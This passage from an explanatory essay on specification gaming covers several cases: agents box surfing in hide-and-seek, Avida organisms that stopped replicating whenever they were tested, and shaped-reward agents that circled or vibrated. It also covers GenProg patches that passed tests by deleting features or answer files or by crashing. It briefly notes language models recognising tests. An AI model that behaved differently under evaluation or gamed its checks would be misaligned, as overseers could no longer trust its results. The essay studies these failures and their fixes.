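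The design of the game supports the researchers' account of the first four stages. They supplied ramps and made objects lockable, which would have been odd choices if they had not hoped that agents would climb and barricade. But Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that "we were not expecting that to happen" about the fifth stage, which the researchers named box surfing. A seeker drags a box next to one of the locked ramps, climbs the ramp, steps onto the box, then grabs the box and rides it to the fort. OpenAI's announcement says that the six strategies included some "which we did not know our environment supported". It does not name them, but it must mean box surfing, since the defense against surfing uses only the ordinary ability to lock a box.

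In the real world, nobody can stand on a crate and drag it along by pulling on it, because their feet push the crate backwards as hard as their hands pull it forwards. The agents could do it because the movement action applied a force directly to the agent's body, whether or not the agent was standing on the ground. When the agent held on to a box, the box moved with it. The physics engine, MuJoCo, calculated this motion correctly, whereas Sims's swimmers were driven by a numerical error. The researchers had chosen a convenient way to make agents move and had not considered what it would allow once an agent was off the floor.

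It is debatable whether box surfing was an exploit. The seekers were supposed to find the hiders, and they did. In the main text, Baker and colleagues present surfing as one of six stages that show how much competition can produce. In the discussion, they list it among the ways agents exploited "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment", and they call for research on avoiding such unwanted behaviours. They report no change to the movement action, and surfing stayed in the game. The hiders countered it by locking the boxes, although teams of one or two hiders often did not have time to lock them all.

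The same passage briefly mentions hiders that ran away from the play area while shielding themselves with boxes, and agents that exploited inaccuracies in the physics simulation. The penalty of −10 for leaving the area was probably added to stop hiders from running away, though the paper explains it only as a way to keep the agents in a reasonable space. In a simpler, single-room version, agents also lost reward for taking an object out of the area, which suggests that some had tried to get rid of the ramps or boxes.

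Whether surfing appeared depended on how long the researchers trained the agents and how varied the game was. The paper's measurements of training speed put the ramp defence at 132.3 million episodes, slightly later than in the table, and reaching that point took 34 hours. At that rate, box surfing came between two and three days later. If the researchers had stopped training when they thought it had run its course, they would have reported only four strategies and missed box surfing. Surfing never appeared in the variants without walls. Three of those variants also had only one agent on each team, and in two of the three the hiders just ran away and used boxes as movable shields. Even someone who had noticed that surfing was possible could not easily have predicted whether a given run would produce it.

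An appendix describes another surprise, this time stating the researchers' expectation before the result. The researchers set up a game in which seekers tried to eat 50 pellets of food in the middle of the area and hiders tried to protect it. They expected the hiders to build a large fort over as much of the food as possible. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase, when the seekers could not move, to push them into a corner and wall them in with boxes. No rule prevented this. The game already had a small penalty for hiders that went too close to the outer walls after the preparation phase. When the researchers extended it to the whole game, the hiders stayed near the middle and used a long box to push the seekers away, which took twice as long to learn. The researchers called the behaviour "completely surprising" and treated it as a success because it was another case of complex cooperation.

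Baker and colleagues knew about this class of failure by the time they published. They place their work in a tradition that includes Sims's creatures, cite the Lehman collection beside their list of exploits, and thank Jeff Clune, one of the collection's organisers, for comments. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that agents quite often exploit an environment or its physics engine in unintended ways. These remarks date from after the training, so they do not prove what the team had in mind when it built the game. But the collection had come out the year before, and Sims's warning was 25 years old. The team could have tested for box surfing in a few minutes by putting an agent on a box, making it grab the box, and applying the movement force. But someone first had to pick this combination of actions from all those the game allowed, and a general warning about simulators gave them no reason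 to pick it.

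## Digital organisms that stopped replicating when tested

Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, set up an evolution experiment to prevent organisms from getting better at replicating. He tested each mutant away from the rest of the population and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms got faster anyway, because they had evolved to stop replicating during the test. They benefited from scoring too low, rather than too high as Sims's creatures had.

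### Programs that earn processor time

Ofria used Avida, a digital evolution platform he began developing with Chris Adami and C. Titus Brown in 1993. As Ofria and Wilke explain in *Avida*, each organism is a program with its own virtual processor. Its genome is a list of instructions from a standard set of 26. To reproduce, it copies the list one instruction at a time, occasionally writing a random instruction by mistake. The world has a fixed number of places, so once it is full, each new organism replaces another, and organisms that copy themselves quickly displace slower ones.

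Organisms can also earn a faster processor by reading numbers, performing a logic operation on them and outputting the correct result. Avida's standard setup rewards nine such operations, the hardest of which compares two numbers digit by digit and records where they match. Avida checks only whether the output is right, not how the organism produced it.

If the processor runs *M* instructions per unit of time and a copy takes *G* instructions, the organism replicates at a rate of *M*/*G*. Suppose a mutation adds a task that doubles *M* but raises *G* from 200 to 220. Even with the extra instructions, the organism replicates about 1.8 times as fast (2 × 200/220).

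### An experiment meant to hold replication constant

According to Lehman and colleagues, including Ofria, the experiment was part of research on how organisms cope with high mutation rates. A fast replicator can lose to a slower one if too many of its copies are defective. In a hypothetical example, two organisms have 100 instructions each. The first makes three copies in the time the second makes two, but it needs 80 of its instructions to work, while the second needs only 20.

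| Copying errors | Working copies, fast organism | Working copies, robust organism |
|---|---|---|
| 1 instruction in 1,000 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 instruction in 100 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

Ofria, Adami, Claus Wilke and two colleagues described this effect in *Nature* in July 2001. They called it "survival of the flattest" because, according to Caltech's announcement, the robust organisms occupy a lower but broader peak in the fitness landscape.

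In an ordinary Avida run, organisms can become more robust and pick up new tasks at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much each change contributes. To study robustness alone, Ofria made the system pause at every mutation and measure the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment. The system deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent and kept the rest in the population. Ofria expected this to stop replication rates from improving.

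Avida's test environment runs an organism until it produces a viable offspring or time runs out. If time runs out, the system treats the organism as dead. Under Ofria's rule, an apparently dead mutant did not count as faster than its parent, so it stayed in the population. That must have seemed harmless, since an organism that cannot replicate leaves no descendants.

### The same numbers every time

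Replication rates stayed constant at first and then began to rise. After what Lehman and colleagues call a period of surprise and confusion, Ofria discovered that he had been giving the organisms the same input numbers in every test. They had evolved to stop replicating when they read those numbers.

Neither of the published accounts describes the genomes, but the rule suggests how this could have happened in two steps:

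1. A mutation makes an organism halt when it reads the test's numbers. In the population it reads other numbers and replicates as before, so the mutation costs it nothing and can spread by chance. In the test it makes no copies, so the system keeps it.
2. A descendant acquires a second mutation, which adds a rewarded task. Normally the system would delete it. But the descendant also halts in the test, so the system keeps it too.

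From then on, the test could not detect any improvement in that lineage. This would also explain the delay, because few improvements could pass the test until some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when tested.

Avida's organisms "recognised" the test only in the sense that they took a different branch when they read certain numbers. They had inherited this response, and it was useless once the numbers changed. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found that large language models sometimes write in their reasoning that a task is probably a test. A language model can do this even with a test it has never seen, because it has learned what tests look like from a great deal of text.

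The accounts differ on what the organisms did when they read the numbers. The science writer Carl Zimmer (2005), who interviewed Ofria for *Discover* magazine, reports that they stopped processing numbers. An organism that only skipped its tasks would lose the extra processor time and replicate at an ordinary speed. Lehman and colleagues write that the organisms stopped replicating altogether. Either behaviour would pass the test, but Ofria's phrase "Let's play dead" fits a halt in replication better. Zimmer wrote much closer to the time of the experiment, but his version is a journalist's summary, while Ofria co-authored the later account.

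### Performing a task half the time

Ofria then used random numbers as the test inputs, drawn from the same distribution as those in the population. This helped, but replication rates continued to rise. The organisms now performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time. A program could do this by making a task depend on its random inputs, for example by performing it only when the first number was odd.

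Lehman and colleagues give the example of an organism that performs a task half the time and so has a 50% chance of passing the test. The system tested organisms only when a mutation occurred, so exact copies of a mutant that had passed went untested and could benefit from the task in every later generation.

Let *p* be the probability that an organism performs the task in a given lifetime, including its run in the test. Suppose that performing it doubles the number of copies the organism leaves. A new mutant then survives the test with probability 1 − *p*, and each generation multiplies its lineage by 1 + *p* on average, relative to organisms without the task. After *n* generations, the expected size of the lineage, compared with that of an ordinary organism, is

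(1 − *p*) × (1 + *p*)ⁿ

| How often the organism performs the task | Just after the test | After 2 generations | After 5 generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% of the time | 0.90 | 1.09 | 1.45 | 2.3 |
| 50% of the time | 0.50 | 1.13 | 3.8 | 29 |
| 90% of the time | 0.10 | 0.36 | 2.5 | 61 |
| Always | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only an organism that always performs the task is certain to fail the test. One that performs it half the time has more than made up for the risk after two generations. One that performs it 90% of the time usually fails, but on average it still does very well over ten generations.

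The calculation leaves out later mutations, which would bring further tests. Suppose one copy in five has a new mutation and the system deletes half of those mutants. The lineage of the organism that performs the task half the time then loses 10% of its members to testing in each generation, but the task increases its size by 50%, so it still grows by 35% per generation relative to the others.

Repeating the test would have helped only up to a point. Ten independent tests would catch an organism that performed the task half the time with more than 99.9% probability. But an organism that performed it one time in twenty would pass all ten about 60% of the time, and it would still gain from the task, though less.

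Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and, as the experiment ran, deleting any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. A program could no longer escape by behaving differently in a separate test, because the system now measured replication in the population itself. The risk of deletion also recurred in every generation. If half the members of a lineage perform the task each generation and the system deletes them, only about one in a thousand of the expected descendants remains after ten generations.

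Avida's design may have made this easier. The system changes an organism's processor speed only when the organism divides, based on the tasks it performed in the cycle just completed. The program could therefore calculate the new speed and delete the organism before it ran any instructions at that speed.

### When the experiment took place

Lehman and colleagues do not date the experiment. They cite the *Nature* study as the research it belonged to, but their reference list dates that study to 2011 instead of 2001, so a reader could place the experiment years after Ofria first described it in public.

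In the *Nature* study, the researchers instead evolved 40 pairs of populations, with one population in each pair mutating at four times the rate of the other, and then made organisms from some of the pairs compete. The abstract does not mention deleting improved mutants, so Ofria's experiment was probably a side project or a follow-up.

A date between about 2000 and 2004 for the episode fits the evidence. Zimmer's article, which places it "not long ago", was the cover story of the February 2005 issue, as he noted on his blog on 8 January that year. In a chapter that reuses material from 2004, Ofria and Wilke mention another experiment then in progress, in which they reversed every neutral mutation and left the helpful and harmful ones alone. That experiment also requires the system to evaluate mutations one by one.

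The 2005 article covers only the constant inputs and the first evasion. Ofria told Zimmer that he had full control over Avida, "except I can't get them to stop adapting". He may not yet have found the solution, or he may have left it out of a story for a general magazine. The second evasion and the lineage tracking are therefore known from an account published in 2018, at least thirteen years after the events if they happened in the same period as the first evasion.

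However, people who knew the laboratory could have corrected mistakes in that account. Dusan Misevic, one of the collection's three organisers, was working on Avida at Michigan State when Zimmer visited. Lehman and colleagues thank Elizabeth Ostrowski for suggesting Avida anecdotes, and for a remark in Ofria's laboratory more than a decade earlier that led to the idea of the collection. But people who knew the laboratory may also have heard the story retold many times.

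### Evasion in other programs and in biology

Ofria almost certainly expected the test to stop replication rates from rising, since the experiment's design made sense only if it would. He told Zimmer, "You'd think that would turn off any further adaptation."

Ofria did know that Avida could produce surprises, since he and Wilke write that organisms find a wide variety of ways to perform their tasks, some of them surprising to a human observer. They also list two differences between the test environment and the population: the test does not reproduce the levels of scarce resources properly, and it runs each organism alone. But they present these as limits on the accuracy of the measurements and do not discuss whether a program could evolve to respond to such a difference.

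Tom Ray's Tierra was a closer precedent. Ray wrote in a paper on the system that freely evolving creatures would discover ways of exploiting one another "that we would never think of". Tierra's hosts had evolved ways to evade parasites, and some even caused the parasites to copy the hosts' genomes. Evolved programs were therefore already known to evade other programs, but there seems to be no earlier report of one that behaved differently when an experimenter tested it. Programs evolved to repair software later evaded their tests in other ways.

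Machine learning researchers already knew the danger of using the same inputs repeatedly. A program could do well on the examples used to train it and badly on new ones, so they kept separate examples to check for this. Ofria's organisms did the reverse, performing badly on the fixed inputs and well on all others. The usual check would still have exposed them, but a researcher who associated the problem with suspiciously good scores might not have thought of it.

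The pattern was well known in biology. Many animals play dead when a predator catches them. Selection alone has made some weeds in rice fields resemble young rice, because farmers who weed by hand pull up the weeds they can tell apart from the crop and leave the rest.

Bacteriologists had used the same principle deliberately. Penicillin kills bacteria only while they are growing. In 1948 Bernard Davis, and independently Joshua Lederberg and Norton Zinder, described how to use this to collect mutants that cannot make a particular nutrient. They put bacteria in a medium that lacked the nutrient and added penicillin. The ordinary bacteria grew and died, while the mutants stopped growing, survived, and could multiply again in a richer medium. Ofria's test likewise removed organisms that replicated well under the test conditions and spared those that replicated well only under others. Richard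 Lenski, a microbiologist who worked on Avida with Ofria, might have seen the resemblance in advance, but neither account mentions whether Ofria discussed the design with him.

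## The bicycle and the soccer robot that collected rewards for progress

In the late 1990s, two pairs of reinforcement learning researchers added rewards to help their agents learn, but the rewards led to unwanted behavior. An agent that was supposed to ride a bicycle to a distant goal rode in circles, and one that was supposed to play soccer stayed beside the ball and touched it repeatedly. In 1999, three computer scientists at Berkeley worked out which extra rewards can never cause this kind of failure.

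### Small rewards along the way

An agent learns only from the rewards it receives. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, an agent that starts by acting at random may never collect it. Shaping adds small rewards for apparent progress, so that the agent can learn from its early attempts. The agent trains on *R* + *F*, where *R* is the task's own reward and *F* is the shaping reward, but the designer still wants the behaviour that is best for *R* alone.

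The idea comes from psychology. Parr's lecture slides *Shaping* (2024) give the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers. The trainer first rewards the dog for going into the closet, later only if it also goes near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them. Parr doubts that constantly adjusting the reward like this is practical with robots and algorithms. A trainer soon stops giving treats to a dog that loiters in the closet, but a program may train for thousands of attempts under one fixed rule.

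### The bicycle

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm gave an agent the task of keeping a simulated bicycle upright while riding it to a goal 1,000 metres away. Randløv was a doctoral student at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen, where Alstrøm supervised the reinforcement learning group.

Balancing alone was hard. At each time step, the agent received the angle of the handlebars and how fast they were turning, and the angle, speed and acceleration of the bicycle's lean. It then chose one of nine combinations of how hard to twist the handlebars and how far to shift the centre of mass to one side. Randløv's follow-up paper, *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the reward for balancing as −1 when the bicycle falls and 0 at every other step.

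The learning algorithm, Sarsa(λ), estimates the future reward from each action in each situation. After every step, it adjusts its estimate for the last action toward the reward just received plus its estimate for the next action. It also corrects its estimates for earlier actions, with smaller corrections for those further back, and λ helps set how fast the corrections shrink. This matters on a bicycle because the mistake that causes a fall may come well before the fall. In the first 151 attempts of one run, the longest ride was 7 metres. On average, an agent fell about 500 times before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds, a ride of 2.8 kilometres.

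At that speed, the trip to the goal takes about six minutes on a perfectly straight course. An agent that has learned only not to fall is unlikely to arrive by accident, so Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for heading the right way. Klassen quotes their description of the result in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). Their first experiments had no penalty for heading the wrong way, and the agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. They observe that such behaviour "was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

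Randløv and Alstrøm do not call the circling a surprise in this passage, but Randløv did write about what she thought a reward would do. Her article on the balancing work appeared in a Danish physics magazine in January 1998. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel* ("How to teach a computer to ride a bicycle"; Randløv, 1998) explains that an agent able to maximise its reward will solve the task. Randløv considers it an enormous practical advantage that the trainer need not know the solution and only has to specify which states are good and which to avoid. Maximising the reward does solve the balancing task, because the agent can avoid the penalty only by staying up. Heading towards the goal also looks like a good state, but an agent can enter it many times without ever arriving.

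Randløv and Alstrøm's explanation of the circling suggests the obvious fix, which is to penalize the agent for driving away. They eventually solved the combined task by using one network to keep the bicycle upright and another to steer it towards the goal.

Later accounts describe the exploit differently. In Parr's slides, the extra reward is for balancing, and the agent may keep circling because turning towards the goal risks a fall. That would be a different mistake from rewarding progress, because an agent rewarded for balancing earns points for every second it stays upright, wherever it is heading.

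### The soccer robot

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) retell the bicycle story and add one about a soccer robot that David Andre and Astro Teller were training. Possession matters in soccer, so Andre and Teller rewarded the robot for touching the ball. The robot learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching the ball as often as possible.

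Ng and colleagues credit this second-hand account to a personal communication and give no numbers, date or description of the robot. Andre was in the same department at Berkeley, so they probably heard it from someone who had been there. But in the same passage they describe the bicycle as riding in "tiny" circles, when a circle with a radius of 50 metres is about as wide as a soccer pitch is long. They understated the size of the circles within a year of the result's publication, so the details of an unpublished result deserve some caution too.

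At about the same time, Andre and Teller published *Evolving Team Darwin United* (1999), which describes a simulated team that they evolved for the 1998 RoboCup, an international robot soccer competition. The paper does not mention a vibrating player. They based their approach on the view that complex behaviour is much easier to specify than to program, which is close to what Randløv had written about bicycles. They feared that a team would learn too slowly from goals and wins alone, so they also gave credit for getting near the ball, kicking it and keeping it out of the team's own half.

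Their scoring rule would have made vibration nearly worthless. Each kind of success counted for more than all the lesser kinds together. They capped the credit for kicking and scaled it to about a hundredth of a point, while a goal earned a whole point and a win earned 20 points more than a draw. Players got credit for nearing the ball only if they had moved at least once, so they could not earn it by standing still while the ball rolled closer. These rules suggest that Andre and Teller had either seen players collect easy points or imagined it, but they do not say which. The robot in the story may have belonged to a different project.

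### Profit on every lap

The bicycle's circles show how an agent can keep collecting a reward for progress. Suppose the agent rides around its starting point in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, earning 1 point for every metre it gets closer to the goal and losing nothing for moving away. Four places on the circle are enough to calculate its reward: the farthest from the goal, the nearest to it, and the two sides in between. The table also shows what happens if the agent loses a point for every metre it moves away.

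| Move | Distance to the goal | Approach rewarded, retreat free | Approach rewarded, retreat charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far point to left side | 1,030 m to 1,000 m | +30 | +30 |
| Left side to near point | 1,000 m to 970 m | +30 | +30 |
| Near point to right side | 970 m to 1,000 m | 0 | −30 |
| Right side to far point | 1,000 m to 1,030 m | 0 | −30 |
| Whole lap | | +60 | 0 |

When there is no penalty for moving away from the goal, each lap earns 60 points. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points and ends the run, so an agent that circles has earned more after 17 laps and can keep going. The soccer robot's loop was shorter. It touched the ball, backed away slightly and touched it again, with no penalty for backing away.

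Circling earns more in total, but more slowly. A lap is about 188 metres long, so the circling agent averages a third of a point per metre, while the agent that rides straight earns 1 point per metre. Circling is therefore the better policy only if the agent gives enough weight to rewards far in the future. Randløv's follow-up paper discounts rewards by 1% for each step of delay in the balancing task, so a reward 500 steps away is worth less than 1% of an immediate one. If the driving experiments used the same discount, and the agent steered many times a second, circling may not have been the best policy even under the faulty reward. The agent may have started circling because a steady curve is easy to balance, and kept circling because nothing in the reward discouraged it.

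### Which extra rewards are safe

Ng and colleagues asked when a designer can add a shaping reward without changing which behaviour is best. They worked with Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task. In this model, the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state.

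Their answer is to give every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and to pay the agent for changes in potential. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, the shaping reward is

*F*(*s*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward *n* steps later counts γⁿ times as much as an immediate one. Whatever potential the designer picks, *R* + *F* and *R* have the same best policies.

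The reason is easiest to see without discounting, when γ = 1. An agent that goes around a loop of four states receives

[Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + [Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + [Φ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + [Φ(*s*₀) − Φ(*s*₃)] = 0

Every potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel, as they do on a loop of any length. The last column of the table shows this for a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal. Along a path that does not return to its start, only the potentials of the two end points remain, so a detour earns no more than the direct route.

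With discounting, the sum over a long run is

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

The γΦ(*s*₁) in the first bracket cancels against the −γΦ(*s*₁) from the second, and so on down the line. After *n* steps only γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀) remains, and the first of these terms shrinks towards zero as long as the potentials stay within fixed limits. So the shaping rewards always add up to −Φ(*s*₀), an amount that depends on where the agent starts and not on anything it does. If *V*(*s*) is the total reward that a policy can expect from state *s* under *R*, its total under *R* + *F* is

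*V′*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − Φ(*s*)

Every policy loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Klassen points out that policies close to the best also stay close to it, which is useful in practice because training seldom finds the very best one.

If γ = 1, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually ends the task, in a final state that yields no further reward and has a potential of zero. The bicycle can end its run by arriving or by falling, so the formula can give it points even for a fall. Suppose it starts 1,000 metres from the goal and falls after riding 600 metres towards it. It has earned 600 points of shaping reward so far, and its potential is −400. The fall takes it to the final state, with a potential of 0, so the formula gives it another 400 points. If a designer removed those points because they seem to reward falling, a fall close to the goal would earn more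 than a fall far away, and the agent might have reason to ride recklessly. With the points included, every run earns 1,000 points of shaping reward, and only *R*, with its penalty for falling, distinguishes a good run from a bad one.

The second half of the theorem covers all other shaping rewards. If *F* cannot be written in terms of a potential, there is some task in which the best policy after adding *F* is not the best for *R*. A designer who knows neither how the environment responds to actions nor what its underlying reward is therefore needs a potential-based *F* to guarantee that the best policy for the shaped reward is also the best for *R*. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) describes potential shaping as the only additive reward that preserves the best policies under arbitrary dynamics, and extends the result to designers who know certain things about the dynamics.

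Other shaping rewards do not always do harm. Suppose the underlying task penalises delay, so that each of the four moves around the bicycle's circle loses 20 points. A lap then earns 60 points from the shaping reward and loses 80, and the agent has no reason to circle. If each move loses only 10 points, a lap gains 20 points overall, and the agent has a reason to circle again. The shaping reward is the same in both cases, so whether it does harm depends on the task. Someone who knows the task well may be able to use a reward that fails the general condition without doing harm. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in each particular task.

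### Using potentials

Ng and colleagues also gave methods for building potentials from distances and from subgoals, and reported that these can cut learning time substantially. In one experiment, an agent crossed a square grid from corner to corner. It lost 1 point for each step, and moved as intended 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. For the potential, they divided the number of squares left to the goal by 0.8, to allow for the failed moves, and made the result negative. This is a rough estimate of the reward still to come. As Klassen explains, a perfect estimate would make learning easy, but a designer who had one would have little need to train an agent.

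A potential for the soccer robot could be 1 when the robot has the ball and 0 when it does not. Without discounting, the robot would earn a point for gaining the ball and lose a point for giving it up. If each small retreat counted as losing the ball, vibrating would earn nothing overall. Otherwise, the robot would earn one point for the first touch and none for later touches.

The method is safe because it changes little. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that several common learning algorithms make the same updates if the designer leaves out the shaping reward and instead adds the potential to the learner's initial estimates. The potential works as a first guess, which experience can correct. The benefit can also be small in complicated systems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that, on a humanoid robot, potentials sped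 up learning only marginally compared with ordinary shaping, although they were much less sensitive to the size of the rewards.

### Which came first

Randløv and Alstrøm presented the bicycle at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 1998, a year before Ng and colleagues presented their theorem there. In their abstract, Ng and colleagues offer the theorem partly as an explanation of "some well-known 'bugs'" in shaping. "Well-known" is a strong term for a single paper from the previous year and a private anecdote, which suggests that people who used shaping had already traded other stories of this kind.

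A more general warning was in print before either paper. In their textbook on reinforcement learning, published in early 1998, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise designers to reward a chess program only for winning. If they also reward it for taking pieces, it might find a way to take pieces but lose the game. Randløv listed the book among her references in January 1998, when the electronic edition was already available. She also used chess as an example in her own article, with a reward or punishment only at the end of the game. She may not have read the warning, or may not have connected it with a bicycle. Following it strictly would have meant giving up shaping, and the learning agent needed some form of help to reach a goal 1,000 metres away.

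This kind of failure had been described before the bicycle went in circles, but only as a reason to avoid rewards for subgoals. Randløv and Alstrøm then traced the circling to the lack of a penalty for riding away from the goal. In 1999, Ng and colleagues added a test that separates safe rewards from unsafe ones. A designer who knows their theorem can add up the shaping reward around a loop on paper, before training anything, and see whether the agent could gain reward by repeating the loop. Sims, by contrast, had warned that evolution would find bugs in a simulator, but gave builders no way to locate them.

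### Mistakes in the reward itself

The theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy for *R* unchanged, so if *R* is wrong, shaping preserves the mistake. The invented kitchen robot from the first section earned more by dropping one mug into the sink repeatedly than by putting all the mugs away. Shaping with a potential would change both totals by the same amount, so the repeated dropping would still earn more.

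The points for mugs are themselves rewards for progress. If the designer made the number of mugs in the sink a potential, lifting one out would lose as many points as dropping it back in earned. But the designer would then need a separate *R* for a tidy kitchen. Andre and Teller had one for soccer, because a match has a winner. Designers do not always have such a reward. For example, OpenAI trained the racing boat in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) on the game's own score.

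Errors of this kind are common even in safety-critical work. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues devised eight simple checks for flaws in a reward function. They applied these checks to published research on self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of the reward functions they examined.

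## Evolved program repairs that passed the tests without fixing the program

Researchers who want to repair software often don't have to invent a scoring rule, as Andre and Teller did for soccer, because most large programs come with automatic tests. GenProg, a tool that researchers at the University of Virginia and the University of New Mexico introduced in 2009, uses such tests as its fitness function. It makes random changes to a faulty program and favours the variants that pass more tests, but some variants that passed every test were useless.

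### How GenProg searches for a repair

A candidate in GenProg is a patch, which is a list of edits to the original program. Le Goues, Forrest and Weimer explain in *Current Challenges in Automatic Software Repair* that each edit deletes a statement, replaces it with another, or inserts another after it. GenProg copies these statements from elsewhere in the same program instead of writing new ones, because programmers who forget a check in one place have often remembered it in another.

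The user supplies two kinds of test. Negative tests demonstrate the bug, so the original program fails them. Positive tests cover things the program already does correctly and must go on doing. The score of a patch is

fitness = *a* × (negative tests passed) + *b* × (positive tests passed)

where *a* is usually larger than *b*, to steer the search towards patches that deal with the bug. A program that does not compile scores zero. GenProg picks high scorers as parents, swaps parts of their edit lists, mutates the results and repeats. It stops as soon as one patch passes all the tests, or when time runs out.

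In runs of up to 12 hours, GenProg found patches that passed all the tests for about half of 105 real bugs in eight open-source programs, which totaled 5.1 million lines of code. But GenProg stops searching when a patch passes all the tests, so this success rate depends on how good the tests were.

### A web server that lost a feature

One of GenProg's first subjects was nullhttpd, a small web server. Browsers use GET requests to fetch pages from a server and POST requests to send it data, such as a completed form. A POST request states the length of its data, and nullhttpd did not check that number. An attacker could state a negative length, overflow the memory set aside for the data, and take control of the server. The right repair is to refuse lengths of zero or less, and another part of nullhttpd already contained a line that did this.

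In the talk *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, Weimer (2013) recalls that on "Day 1" the team had five positive tests, such as fetching the home page, and one negative test, the attack. GenProg repaired the server by removing its ability to handle POST requests. When the team added a sixth positive test, GenProg produced a good repair.

| Version of the server | Five GET tests | Attack by POST | Ordinary POST request |
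|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Pass | Fail | Works |
| POST handling removed | Pass | Pass | Does not work |
| Length check added | Pass | Pass | Works |

Without a test for the last column, both repairs get a perfect score, and the search returns whichever it reaches first, which is likely to be the deletion. Suppose GenProg has 10 places to edit and 1,000 statements to copy, and picks each of its three types of edit equally often. A single mutation then has a 1 in 30 chance of deleting the POST block and a 1 in 30,000 chance of inserting the right check in the right place.

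### The empty list

MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluated GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the output numbers were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had nothing out of order.

A test with this flaw might look like this:

```
function test_sort(program, input):
    output = program(input)
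    for i from 1 to length(output) - 1:
        if output[i] > output[i + 1]:
            return FAIL
    return PASS
```

The test looks for a pair of neighbours in the wrong order. An empty list has no neighbours, so the loop never runs and the test returns PASS. The obvious repair is to check that the output is as long as the input, but a program could then pass by repeating one number. The test has to check that every number appears as often in the output as in the input:

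```
function test_sort(program, input):
    output = program(copy(input))
    for each number n in input or output:
        if count(n, output) ≠ count(n, input):
            return FAIL
    for i from 1 to length(output) - 1:
        if output[i] > output[i + 1]:
            return FAIL
    return PASS
```

For the input 3, 1, 2, the three checks give these results:

| Output | In order | Right length | Right numbers |
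|---|---|---|---|
| Empty list | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 3, 3, 3 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 3, 1, 2 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 1, 2, 3 | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The repaired test gives the program a copy of the input because many sorting programs rearrange the list they receive. If the program could change the test's own list, it could empty that list and return it, and the two empty lists would match.

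Lehman and colleagues, including Weimer and Forrest, explain that people write tests with human programmers in mind. No programmer would fix a sorting routine by making it return nothing, so a tester checking a colleague's work has little reason to guard against it.

### The missing answer files

Another experiment gave a candidate higher fitness the closer its output was to the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly got perfect scores. The researchers read through these programs and found that they were still plainly broken. One candidate had deleted the text files when it ran, and from then on the test gave every candidate a perfect score.

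Weimer gives a slightly different version, in which the repair deleted the trusted output and printed nothing. That repair would pass a test that treats a missing file as empty, but such a test would not explain perfect scores for candidates that did print something. A test that counted the differing lines reported by the Unix program *diff* would explain both versions. When a file is missing, *diff* sends an error message to a separate channel and lists no differing lines, so the count is zero whatever the candidate printed.

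This exploit needed to happen only once, because the damage outlasted the program that caused it. Unlike the exploits of Sims's creatures, it did not spread by selection, since every candidate received the same score and the program that deleted the files gained no advantage. Giving each candidate a fresh copy of the answer files would prevent this, as would comparing the outputs in a separate program that the candidates cannot reach.

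Lehman and colleagues cite *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (Schulte, Forrest and Weimer, 2010) for this story, but the story does not appear in that paper. The paper does explain that random changes to assembly code, the low-level instructions a processor carries out, could make a candidate program do almost anything. Schulte's team therefore ran candidates inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps a misbehaving program away from the real one. The virtual machine does not protect any answer files stored inside it with the candidate.

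### Programs that slept, crashed and sent email

A mutated program can easily get stuck in an infinite loop, so the GenProg team limited how much processor time each candidate could use. Some candidates then slept forever, which used no processor time, so they never reached the limit.

Neither Weimer nor Lehman and colleagues report that the sleeping programs passed any tests. The programs may only have delayed the experiment, in which case they evaded a safeguard without earning a better score. Weimer lists them with other nuisances: programs that killed the process that started them, programs that used so much memory that Linux shut down GenProg itself, and programs that emailed the developers so often that Amazon, which was renting computers to the team, warned the developers about spam. A limit on elapsed time, such as the eight seconds Schulte and colleagues allowed, stops a sleeping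 program as well as a busy one.

Crashing earned a perfect score in at least one case. When GenProg worked on the programming language PHP, PHP's test software and the team's software gave different meanings to the number that Unix returns when a program ends. GenProg's repair made PHP crash every time, which the tests recorded as a pass.

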